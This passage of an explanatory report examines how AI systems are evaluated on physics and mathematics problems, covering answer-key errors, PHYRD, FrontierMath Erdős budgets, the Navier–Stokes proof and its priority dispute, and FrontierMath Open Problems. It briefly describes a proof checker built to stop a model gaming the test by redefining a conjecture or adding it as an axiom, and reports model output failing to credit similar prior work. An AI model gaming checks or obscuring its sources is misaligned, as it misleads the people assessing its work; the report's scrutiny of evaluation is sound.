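A model can also do the physics correctly and still give a final answer that is marked wrong. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 derived the right expression for a conserved charge, but then failed the problem because it multiplied the expression by a constant to match the usual textbook form. Claude Sonnet 5 failed one problem because it did not put its correct answer in a box. Among the better-scoring half of the models, nearly a third of the errors were failures to give the requested answer in the requested form.

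The 7.2% figure is only a rough estimate. The human experts agreed with Opus 5 on whether the working supported the answer only 73% of the time. Opus 5 was also given the reference solution, which may not help with this task. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models on solutions with a right answer but an error in the working. The models detected about 52% of these errors without the official answer and about 44% with it, a difference that could be chance. An AI judge could therefore miss many of the cases that Liu and colleagues were trying to count.

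### PHYRD: changing the conditions

In PHYRD a right final expression is not enough. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, divide each problem into parts, usually four or five, and grade every part against a list of requirements that can include the derivation. There are two sets:

- *Reproduce* has 63 problems, in which the model derives a published result from stated assumptions.
- *Discover* has 43 problems, in which something in a published study has changed and the model works out the consequences.

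Five models attempted the *Reproduce* problems without tools. They got between 80% and 88% of the parts right, but completed only 49% to 68% of the problems. Most of the incomplete responses missed just one part. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, got 31 parts wrong, 20 of them because its argument was incomplete or unsupported, such as when it stated the result without the derivation the problem asked for. Grading only the final answers would probably have passed many of these.

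On the *Discover* problems, also without tools, the models completed between 19% and 74%. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max fell from 52% on *Reproduce* to 19% on *Discover*, and DeepSeek v4 Pro fell from 65% to 56%, but GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 68% to 74%. The novelty of the *Discover* problems therefore does not explain the pattern.

The two sets also contain different problems on a different mix of subjects, and a *Discover* problem usually has one more part where a model can make a mistake. Arithmetic also affects the scores. When the models could use symbolic-computation and search tools on the *Discover* problems, Qwen's score doubled to 40% and DeepSeek's rose to 77%. On problems that the models answered both with and without the tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors stayed about the same. To isolate the effect of changed conditions, Zhang and colleagues would have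 to test the models on each problem in both its original and its altered form.

Even a clean comparison would measure how well a model adapts a known argument, not whether it can find a new method. The problem statement lists what has changed, what hasn't and what to derive, and Zhang and colleagues had already solved it. None of the problems requires the model to settle an open question.

Adapting an argument can still be demanding. One *Discover* problem requires a bigger change than the new exponent in TheoPhysEval's black-string problem. It concerns a matrix C whose eigenvalues collide in two separate pairs, and the new conditions bring the two collisions together as a parameter v goes to zero. The natural approach is to split the problem with two projectors, E₊ and E₋, one for each pair:

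E₊ = (C + C⁻¹ − (2 + u − v)I) / 2v

E₋ = −(C + C⁻¹ − (2 + u + v)I) / 2v

Here u is a second parameter and I is the identity matrix. Both projectors diverge as v goes to zero, so a solver who keeps treating the pairs separately gets infinities. In their sum, the divergent terms cancel and leave exactly I. The solver has to recognize that the old method fails in this limit and treat all four eigenvalues together.

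Strong models sometimes miss this kind of breakdown. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol kept getting wrong after the corrections, and one recurring mistake was using a valid result where it does not apply. In a question about a projectile that explodes in flight, the model applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to their landing points in all four attempts. The rule only relates the fragments' positions at the same moment, and they can land at different times.

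Open problems are even harder. The same team tried several in theoretical physics, using the kind of agents that have succeeded on conjectures in mathematics, and has not yet fully solved any of them.

### What a matching answer establishes

If the answer key is right and the answer is too specific to guess, a match shows that the AI's answer is correct. It also rules out any uncorrected mistake that would have changed the answer, but it doesn't rule out other mistakes.

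Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions that three models wrote to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and corrected the official answers where necessary. Overall, 55% of the solutions were free of errors, compared with 84% of the 154 that had the right final answer. Most of the errors in the other 24 solutions with right answers were in a side remark, an approach that the model later dropped or repaired, or a detail that did not affect the result. The argument for the answer failed in only two, so in this sample 99% of the solutions with a right answer had an essentially sound argument for it.

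One of those two shows how the form of a question affects what a matching answer can establish. The task was to count the values in a certain spectrum that lie below 14. The model argued wrongly that the values above zero come in identical pairs. Two of them are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right. The mistake would have shown if the question had asked for the values to two decimal places.

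More decimal places do not stop a model from recalling an answer, however. Opus 4.6's formula for the central charge was too specific to guess, but any model that had read enough string theory could have recalled it. CritPt's organisers aimed for unpublished problems with detailed answers, which guard against both guessing and recall. But a more detailed answer depends on more conventions, and the problem has to state them all, as the missing factor of four showed.

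A physicist who needs only the number can rely on a result that matches a correct answer key. Someone who wants to reuse the derivation on another problem still has to read it, because a mistake that didn't affect the first answer may change the next one.

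## FrontierMath Erdős and Navier–Stokes: a fixed budget and an open one

Open problems in mathematics have no answer key, unlike the physics tests described so far, whose keys are sometimes wrong. For most of 2026, the main evidence that AI could solve open problems was what AI companies chose to announce. Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September to get better evidence by giving every model the same problems and the same small budget. A week later, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, on a budget tens of thousands of times as large.

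### Five gaps in the evidence

Tao had complained in August that hardly anyone was gathering evidence about AI and mathematics under controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom divide the complaint into four gaps and add a fifth of their own:

1. **Reporting bias.** Companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so nobody can work out a success rate.
2. **Cost.** They often do not disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.
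3. **Human guidance.** Skilled mathematicians may have steered the AI, and outsiders rarely see the prompts.
4. **Contamination.** Much of a solution may already have been in the literature.
5. **Comparison across models.** Different models have seldom tried the same problems under the same conditions, so nobody knows which of them could have solved a problem, or when AI first became able to.

OpenAI's August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, has the first two gaps. It presents "a selection of ten results" on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI gave a cost of under $2,000 for each problem but not the number of other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. Each result cost at most $2,400 if OpenAI tried twelve problems to get the ten, but could have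 cost up to $200,000 if it tried a thousand.

OpenAI disclosed more with its October release. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the number of problems attempted and the average computing per result, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. But Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten results. They also point out that one of the most important results, which rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the strip where they could lie, did not come from the standard procedure. The three-hour average therefore can't be used to estimate how much computing that result took.

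### One attempt per problem

Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős from 652 that were open on his website, and the choice reflects his tastes. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, and a single insight might settle several of them. Three others give different answers to the question of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that any two points exactly one unit apart have different colours. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so a model that proved one of the three could immediately disprove the other two.

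To solve a problem, a model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Fifty of the Lean statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI had an AI write the other 18, and Bloom checked them against the original problems. A program called Comparator checks each proof on a separate machine. It accepts a proof only if the statement and definitions match a trusted copy and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. This keeps a model from cheating by changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or by adding the conjecture as an axiom.

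Each model gets one attempt per conjecture and works without human guidance until it succeeds, spends $300 or reaches 72 hours. It can run programs and delegate work to other agents. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

This design closes four of the gaps, because Epoch AI fixed the list of problems in advance, reported every result, limited the spending and tested each model under the same conditions without human help. It only partly closes the contamination gap, because the literature can contain most of the argument even for an open problem.

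### Two problems out of 68

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

In one of the two, number 126 on Bloom's website, we add every pair from a set of n different whole numbers and count the primes that divide at least one of the sums. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Pál Turán proved that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra's best proof shows that it grows at least as fast as √n. Ignoring constant factors, this raises the guaranteed number of primes for a million starting numbers from about 14 to 1,000.

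The other, number 74, is about colouring graphs, which are sets of points with edges between some of them. The two ends of an edge must have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could be extremely close to needing only two colours and still need infinitely many. "Close" means that any piece with n points can be coloured with two colours after deleting at most f(n) edges, where f grows without limit but as slowly as one likes. Astra disproved their conjecture by showing that if f grows slowly enough, three colours are always enough.

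With one attempt per model, a lead of two problems to none could easily be luck. Luck is much less likely here because Astra solved number 74 in all six of its attempts and number 126 in all four, and a model with the same ability would be very unlikely to fail on both.

Epoch AI made these further attempts outside the test, some with larger budgets or a different agent set-up. They brought the number of conjectures that Astra had solved at least once to five:

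| Problem | Outcome | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets with distinct sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: nearly two-colourable graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: primes dividing sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees in graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: growth rates of edge counts | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

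### A short proof that missed the limit

Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture is that any graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, as long as k is no larger than n. Mathematicians had proved many special cases before Astra proved the full conjecture with a counting argument that Adamczewski and Bloom call "surprisingly short and elegant".

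Suppose the graph has m edges. List its points in any order, v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, and mark one point vⱼ that shares an edge with v₁. There are 2m ways to choose v₁ and vⱼ, since either end of an edge can come first, and (n − 1)! ways to arrange the rest of the list around them. The total number of marked lists is therefore

2m(n − 1)!

Now take a tree T with k points. Astra showed by induction that the same total is at most

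C(T) + (k − 2)n!

where C(T) is the number of marked lists in which the points from v₁ to vⱼ contain a copy of T growing from v₁. If the graph contains no copy of T, C(T) is zero, and so

2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges than this must therefore contain T.

The conjecture counts as unsolved in Astra's score because Astra spent over $500 on it in the scored run and failed. In a later attempt, it succeeded for $363. The pricing error that let Astra spend $405 on problem 1 also let it spend more than $300 here. A larger budget alone would thus not have saved the scored attempt, which also needed better luck.

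### What the $300 limit hides

Part of every budget goes on writing the proof in Lean, which can cost more than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. OpenAI's proof about unit distances is 18 pages, but a Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the Lean library lacked. At an assumed ten tokens per line and GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens, writing those lines once without a mistake would cost $600. An AI could therefore find such a proof cheaply and still score zero. The 3% measures the ability to find and formalise a proof for $300, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that it may substantially understate mathematical ability.

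A single limit also gives only one point on the curve of success against budget. Nobody has measured that curve properly, but the successes in the table allow a rough estimate. For any limit, the estimated number of problems solved is the sum, across problems, of the share of Astra's attempts that succeeded for no more than that amount. With a $200 limit, four of the six attempts on problem 74 and two of the four on problem 126 would still have succeeded, so the estimate is 0.67 + 0.50, or about 1.2 problems.

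| Limit per attempt | Problems Astra would solve on average, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3 |
| $200 | 1.2 |
| $300 | 2.0 |
| $500 | 2.6 |
| $1,500 | 3.2 |

The last two figures are probably too low, because many of the failed attempts stopped before spending that much. An agent that knows it has less money may also work differently. But the table shows how much a score of 3% depends on the $300 limit. It also shows that Astra would often have scored zero with a limit of $100.

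Further successes seem to get expensive quickly. At $300 each, 68 attempts cost about $20,000 and solved two problems, or about $10,000 per problem. Solving five in total cost over $220,000 across all attempts, or over $44,000 per problem. Including the scored run, Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures without solving any.

A better model can achieve more than extra attempts can. On the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. This 25% is not comparable to Astra's score of 3%, because the list includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any amount of human help, and OpenAI's internal model did not have to produce its Lean proofs within a $300 limit.

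### The Navier–Stokes theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid of constant density that cannot be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid, and the second keeps its volume constant. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that generalised solutions always exist, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time.

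In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Proving any one of four statements wins the prize. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Under C and D, there is some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force for which the fluid does not stay smooth, either in infinite space (C) or in periodic space (D).

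OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D, with a complete Lean version. In the proof, a smooth outside force makes a fluid initially at rest blow up in finite time, while its total energy stays finite. The blow-up happens in a vortex that spirals inward and gets longer and thinner as it speeds up.

The force has to be smooth for the theorem to be interesting. Anyone can write down a flow that blows up, put it into the first equation and call whatever is left over f. Normally that f also becomes infinite, so the force has just pushed the fluid to infinite speed. In OpenAI's solution, the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

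Proving C and D left open whether A and B were false, because a fluid might blow up only when an outside force pushes it in the right way. Ten weeks later, on 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the fluid can blow up with no outside force. Terence Tao (November 2026) describes the proof in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...". This proof also has a version that a computer can check.

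### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI started its effort on 1 September with an internal model that it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It assigned groups of agents to all the open Millennium problems and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove A and B and others C and D, so the agents could not tell from the prompts which way the answer went. The agents could run programs and read a stored copy of the internet.

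The first important success was on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The step from Euler to Navier–Stokes is large because, as Quanta Magazine explains, even a tiny amount of friction profoundly changes how a fluid behaves. The staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's Codex to collect each group's best ideas, and passed these on to the others.

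A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The run did not meet FrontierMath Erdős's requirement for autonomy, because people decided where to send the agents and what to show them. But OpenAI says the mathematics in the later prompts came from the agents' earlier work.

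OpenAI did not publish the cost. Von Hippel's figure of $15 million on 4gravitons matches an estimate by Willison, who applied GPT-6 Astra's public rates to the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems they attempted. About 130 billion of those tokens were for Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million at the same rates. Both figures leave out the cost of the text the agents read and assume the price of a weaker model. A newsletter headline reprinted in AInauten's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* puts Navier–Stokes alone at over $40 million but gives no calculation. The $15 million is therefore a rough estimate of the whole effort at retail prices, and OpenAI may have paid much more or less.

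### The dispute over the method

Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying these equations for almost a year with the help of Claude and Codex. According to Willison's summary of their account, they had a breakthrough on 15 August, a proof that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under an outside force. Mathematicians regard this as a step towards Navier–Stokes.

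Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method for the full problem, Scientific American reports. He says he asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt and eventually learned that it did so after information about the pair's work had reached the company. The pair had been putting all their drafts into Codex. When Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions, OpenAI told him it had not looked up user data. He asked again about training and says he got no answer.

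OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort. It says it had heard that two Millennium problems had been solved, and realised only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and it recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force. It thinks de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out. Live Science ("Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026) reports that the company went further, saying that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That period includes the August breakthrough.

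The proofs give mixed evidence of copying. OpenAI's mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said its model solved the Euler problem by totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. Both teams could have started from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who, according to Scientific American, had spent several years on a possible approach to the problem. The similarity is therefore weak evidence on its own, though it would be strong evidence if the method had existed only in Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts. Records of the model's training data would be much better evidence, but only OpenAI has them.

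The theorem is correct whichever side of the dispute is right, because a computer has checked the proof. The dispute matters for judging how much of the method the agents found for themselves. Even on OpenAI's account, the agents had some indirect help, because the rumour encouraged the company to spend millions on problems that most people would have thought out of reach. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for someone to find it with agents.

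### What $15 million would buy

At $300 each, $15 million would pay for 50,000 attempts of the kind in FrontierMath Erdős, or about 735 for each of the 68 conjectures. The $6.5 million share for Navier–Stokes alone would pay for nearly 22,000. If 3% of 50,000 attempts succeeded, they would produce about 1,500 proofs, so a single theorem looks like poor value by comparison.

But most of those 1,500 would be new proofs of problems 74 and 126. Astra's 3% is an average over two problems that it solves nearly every time and many that it may never solve at this budget. If one attempt has a probability p of solving a particular problem, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts solves it is

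1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1 in 10,000, then 735 attempts have a 7% chance of producing a success and 50,000 attempts have a 99% chance. If p is zero, no number of attempts will succeed. A single failure at $300 is not enough evidence to distinguish these cases, nor are even the few repeated attempts that Epoch AI made.

Agents in separate attempts also can't share their work, and sharing may have mattered most in OpenAI's run. If the 10,000 agents in the successful group wrote nearly all of the 130 billion tokens, each wrote about 13 million, worth $650. Astra's unsuccessful attempts on the Erdős problems cost between $545 and $572 each, so the spending per agent was similar. But OpenAI's agents sent one another 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, and they could build on the Euler proof and on other groups' ideas. Agents in 50,000 separate attempts would each start from nothing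 and repeat many of the same mistakes.

The two efforts also used different models, and OpenAI decided where to spend its money after seeing early results. It moved agents to Navier–Stokes because the Euler proof had made that problem look promising. Epoch AI had to give each conjecture the same budget, however hopeless it looked, so that the score would be a success rate. So neither the $300 nor the $15 million gives a price per theorem that applies to the other effort's problems.

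### "AI can solve this" and "AI can solve this for $300"

Let P(b) be the probability that a given AI system solves a given problem with a budget of b dollars. "AI can solve this problem" means that P(b) is above zero for some system and some affordable budget. One verified success establishes this, however much it cost. "AI can solve this problem for $300" is a claim about P(300) for a particular system, and testing it requires a fixed $300 limit and preferably several attempts.

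There can be evidence for either claim without evidence for the other. Astra has solved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, but no attempt has yet succeeded on a $300 budget. OpenAI's success with Navier–Stokes likewise shows that some AI system could solve the problem, but not whether a single agent with $300 had any chance. Astra's failure on 66 of the 68 conjectures in the scored run is no reason to think that AI can't solve them. By the end of October, people and AI systems had solved 15 of those 66.

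Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A government that wants to know what the best-funded laboratory could do should look at the largest efforts, even if they are few and the companies disclose little. A mathematician deciding whether to spend a small grant on an AI system needs the success rate at that price of a model that is on sale. No mathematician outside OpenAI could have bought the Navier–Stokes run in September, because the model was internal. Von Hippel draws a similar contrast about the nine-loop calculation, which cost about $1,000 on a public model. He thinks we learn little from it about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs, but a lot about what a theoretical physicist with $1,000 to spare can do now.

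## FrontierMath Open Problems: judging significance and novelty

FrontierMath Erdős counts every conjecture equally, although the audience for a proof might range from a dozen specialists to every mathematician. Epoch AI's other collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, sorts them by how much a solution would matter. It started with 14 problems in January 2026 and had 50 by the end of July.

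### Easy to check, hard to find

Epoch AI accepts only problems whose solutions can be checked by a computer program, called a verifier, so that it can test models without asking mathematicians to read every attempted proof. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 table in which every entry is 1 or −1. For any two rows, multiplying the two entries in each column and adding up the products must give zero. A laptop can quickly check all 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are 2^446,224 possible tables to search.

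Other problems require a construction for every whole number n, so the model writes an algorithm. The verifier runs it on values of n for which nobody knows a construction. Passing this test is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works in general.

A model does not have to write anything in Lean, so a good idea cannot fail merely because it takes too much work to formalise. But verifiers suit only problems whose solution is an object or an algorithm. Dan Romik, one of three mathematicians on Epoch AI's editorial board, points out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would qualify but a proof would not. The most famous theorem that AI has helped to prove could not have been in the collection for the same reason.

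### Rating problems before anyone solves them

Mathematicians propose problems from their own fields, and the editorial board reviews how significant a solution would be. Epoch AI defines four tiers of significance. The examples in the table come from Epoch AI's launch announcement, *FrontierMath*.

| Tier | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Open for at least ten years and tried by at least two independent teams, but no large research programme depends on it | Construct graphs that improve a bound in Ramsey theory |
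| Solid result | A strong specialist would be happy to do work of this standard regularly, but few people outside the subfield would notice | Construct certain surfaces with as many singular points as one likes |
| Major advance | A typical number theorist or graph theorist, say, would make time to learn how the solution works in outline | Find a polynomial whose solutions have the symmetry group M₂₃ |
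| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field would want to hear of it, and it might be among the best results of the year | Find an algorithm that decides whether changing one crossing can untie a knot |

Epoch AI assigned each problem a significance tier before it was solved, and compares this to preregistration, in which scientists state what will count as a success before running an experiment. Once a problem is solved, judgements of its significance can be biased in either direction. A company that has just solved it has a reason to call it important, while a mathematician who has just read a short solution may decide that it was never hard. Rating the problem beforehand avoids both biases. If two tiers seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the lower one.

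The launch announcement also lists reasons to discount a success. Besides human guidance and contamination, it mentions that a company might have used a supercomputer to search for the answer, or that the verifier might have accepted something weaker than the mathematician intended.

The estimates of difficulty are less reliable than those of significance. For each problem, contributors guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need for a 50% chance of solving it. Their guesses ranged from one week to ten years, and they generally warned that these might be no better than noise.

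### Problems with no solution

Some of the problems may be impossible. A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it cannot confirm that no such object exists. An object might also exist but be too large to check. Epoch AI excluded problems that most mathematicians expect to have no solution, but kept important ones on which mathematicians disagree. Solving one of these would amount to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which may well be true.

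Epoch AI estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that 10% to 40% have no solution of the required form. With 50 problems, that is 5 to 20. An AI that had solved 30 might have solved every solvable problem, or only two-thirds of them. Daniel Litt, another member of the board, says nobody will ever know when models have exhausted the collection.

Epoch AI also retires each problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the answer. It therefore doesn't give models percentage scores. The collection can show that AI is able to solve a problem of a given significance, but not how often it succeeds. In June, Epoch AI also stopped displaying failures on its website.

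### The first solution

AI first solved one of the problems in March 2026. Will Brian of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte and Paul Larson had posed it in a 2019 paper and had tried several times to solve it. The problem concerns hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points together with groups of those points, called edges, which can be any size.

H(n) is the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point lies in at least one edge and, for any choice of edges, at most n points lie in exactly one of the chosen edges.

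For n = 2, we can use points 1, 2 and 3 with the edges {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Choosing either edge alone gives a count of two, and choosing both also gives two, because point 2 lies in both edges and so doesn't count. So H(2) is at least 3.

Mathematicians already knew that H(n) is at least kₙ, where k₁ = 1 and

kₙ = ⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊(n+1)/2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. One way to get this many points is to take two smaller hypergraphs, one for each half of n, and add the same ⌊n/2⌋ new points to every edge of both. If we choose one edge, its old and new points total at most n. If we choose more than one, the new points no longer count, and the old ones total at most n. The three-point example is the first case of this construction, with point 2 as the new point.

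Brian suspected that this could be improved. The challenge was to write a program that beats kₙ by some constant factor for every n ≥ 15.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. A formal version, *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, organises the argument around "frames" and the substitution of hypergraphs into them. We can see how this kind of construction helps by using three pieces instead of two. For n = 6, the old formula gives 13 points. Take three copies of the three-point example, and make these additions:

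1. For each pair of copies, add one point that lies in all the edges of both.
2. Add two more points that lie in every edge of all three copies.

This makes 9 + 3 + 2 = 14 points. A single edge contains two points from its own copy, two from step 1 and both from step 2, so the count is six. One edge from each of two copies gives four old points and two from step 1, which is again six. With one edge from each of the three copies, only the six old points count. No other choice gives more than six. If we repeat the three-way step for larger and larger n, the hypergraphs eventually have about 5% more points than with the two-way step, which is the kind of improvement Brian wanted. GPT-5.4 Pro's construction may differ in detail.

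In Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Brian, who posed the problem, called GPT-5.4 Pro's solution exciting. He said it removed an inefficiency from the old construction, and he wanted to understand why the new lower bound matched the known upper bound so well. He had earlier wondered whether the same approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. GPT-5.4 Pro's contribution was therefore largely to make a plausible idea he had already considered work, which is weak evidence of a new method.

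Later tests suggest that Barreto and Price, who wrote the prompts, were not essential to solving the problem. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved nothing when Epoch AI first tested it on the collection, as Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports. Epoch AI later ran several other models four times each in its standard agent software. Gemini 3.1 Pro and a high-effort setting of GPT-5.4 each solved the problem twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking failed every time, but a model with a one-in-four chance per attempt would fail four times in a row 32% of the time. These tests are therefore only modest evidence that the ability was new.

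### Second thoughts about significance

Brian had placed the problem in the lowest tier. He had predicted that a solution would merit publication in a specialist journal and be fairly likely to lead to more mathematics. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* notes that his reaction afterwards matched these predictions. He planned to publish the result, possibly with further work prompted by the AI's ideas.

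But in July, Epoch AI removed the problem from the collection. According to the change log on its *FrontierMath* page, it had decided "in hindsight" that the problem was not notable enough. In March, it had removed another problem for which an AI had produced a solution, because it judged that no solution would be publishable in its own right.

Rating problems in advance is supposed to prevent this. The July removal may have an innocent explanation, since the lowest tier requires a problem to be at least ten years old and this one dates from 2019. Even so, anyone who counts only the problems still in the collection will miss two AI solutions. Brian's original rating seems a better guide to the result's value, because he made it before he knew who would solve the problem or how.

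### The tally by tier

By mid-September, AI had solved or helped to solve problems in at least three of the four tiers. The hypergraph problem was in the lowest tier. In late July, David Turturean, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro, solved a problem in the "solid result" tier about the symmetries of the 2-adic numbers. In August, Huang and colleagues solved the M₂₃ problem, in the "major advance" tier, with substantial help from AI.

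M₂₃ is one of the 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification of finite simple groups. Number theorists want to know which groups can be the symmetry group of the solutions of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. M₂₃ was the last sporadic group for which nobody had found such a polynomial.

The number of these solutions credited to AI depends on a rule that Epoch AI changed. It first listed the M₂₃ problem as solved by humans, because one member of the team said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. On 16 September, it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and applied it to several earlier solutions. For a simple split between human and AI solutions, it suggests counting these as AI solutions.

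In August, a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution to the Hadamard matrix problem and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally listed the problem as solved by AI, and said it would change the listing if it learned that the people had supplied much of the core mathematics.

### Why novelty has to wait

A problem's significance can be rated in advance because it depends mainly on the question, but novelty depends on how the problem is solved. Epoch AI says that nobody can know which of its problems need new theory until someone has solved them and others have studied the solutions. It also says that even the best AI results had applied known techniques, but this describes the situation in July 2026, before the results on the Riemann hypothesis.

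Bloom, the third member of the editorial board, suggests asking whether the methods are new or combine existing ideas, whether they solve other problems, and whether they change how mathematicians understand a subject or are tricks that work only once. He warns that the answers may take years or decades to become clear.

### The unit-distance disproof: old tools that others could reuse

The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May was the strongest example available to Epoch AI when it made that statement. Nine points in a line give eight pairs one unit apart, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Erdős showed that a grid with carefully chosen spacing gives slightly more of these pairs when there are many points, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI's model disproved this by taking a higher-dimensional lattice, chosen for its symmetries, and flattening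 it onto the plane.

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematicians who checked the proof were impressed but did not think the tools were new. Timothy Gowers of the University of Cambridge wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new but had "executed like an amazing mathematician".

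Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought the experts who gathered to check the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. Most people had believed Erdős and tried to prove the conjecture. She also found very similar ideas in the literature that the model's output did not credit, so a reader who relied on that output would have overestimated how original the proof was.

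The result does meet Bloom's test of being useful elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, researchers adapted its core technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. An unfamiliar combination of old tools can evidently be as reusable as a new method. Litt at first thought the model had been lucky to find a problem where experts had missed a fairly simple approach, but he guessed that such problems were not rare.

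### Zeta zeros: a "new real idea"

James Maynard of the University of Oxford went further about Claude's August result on the zeros of the zeta function. He told Scientific American that the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. He was talking about the proportion of zeros that mathematicians can prove lie on the critical line, not about the Riemann hypothesis itself.

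According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude combined a recent series of papers by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a paper Bombieri published in 2000. It used a quadratic form, a function that assigns a positive or negative number to each direction in a large space. Zeros on the line give rise to positive directions, and zeros off it to negative ones. Anthropic identifies the decisive step as treating the positive and negative parts of the space together. Claude then used an inequality to get information about the number of directions from two totals.

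An elementary inequality shows that if 100 numbers add up to 80 and their squares add up to 100, at least 64 of the numbers must be positive. Claude's inequality is about the rank of the quadratic form, but it also uses the total of a quantity and the total of its square.

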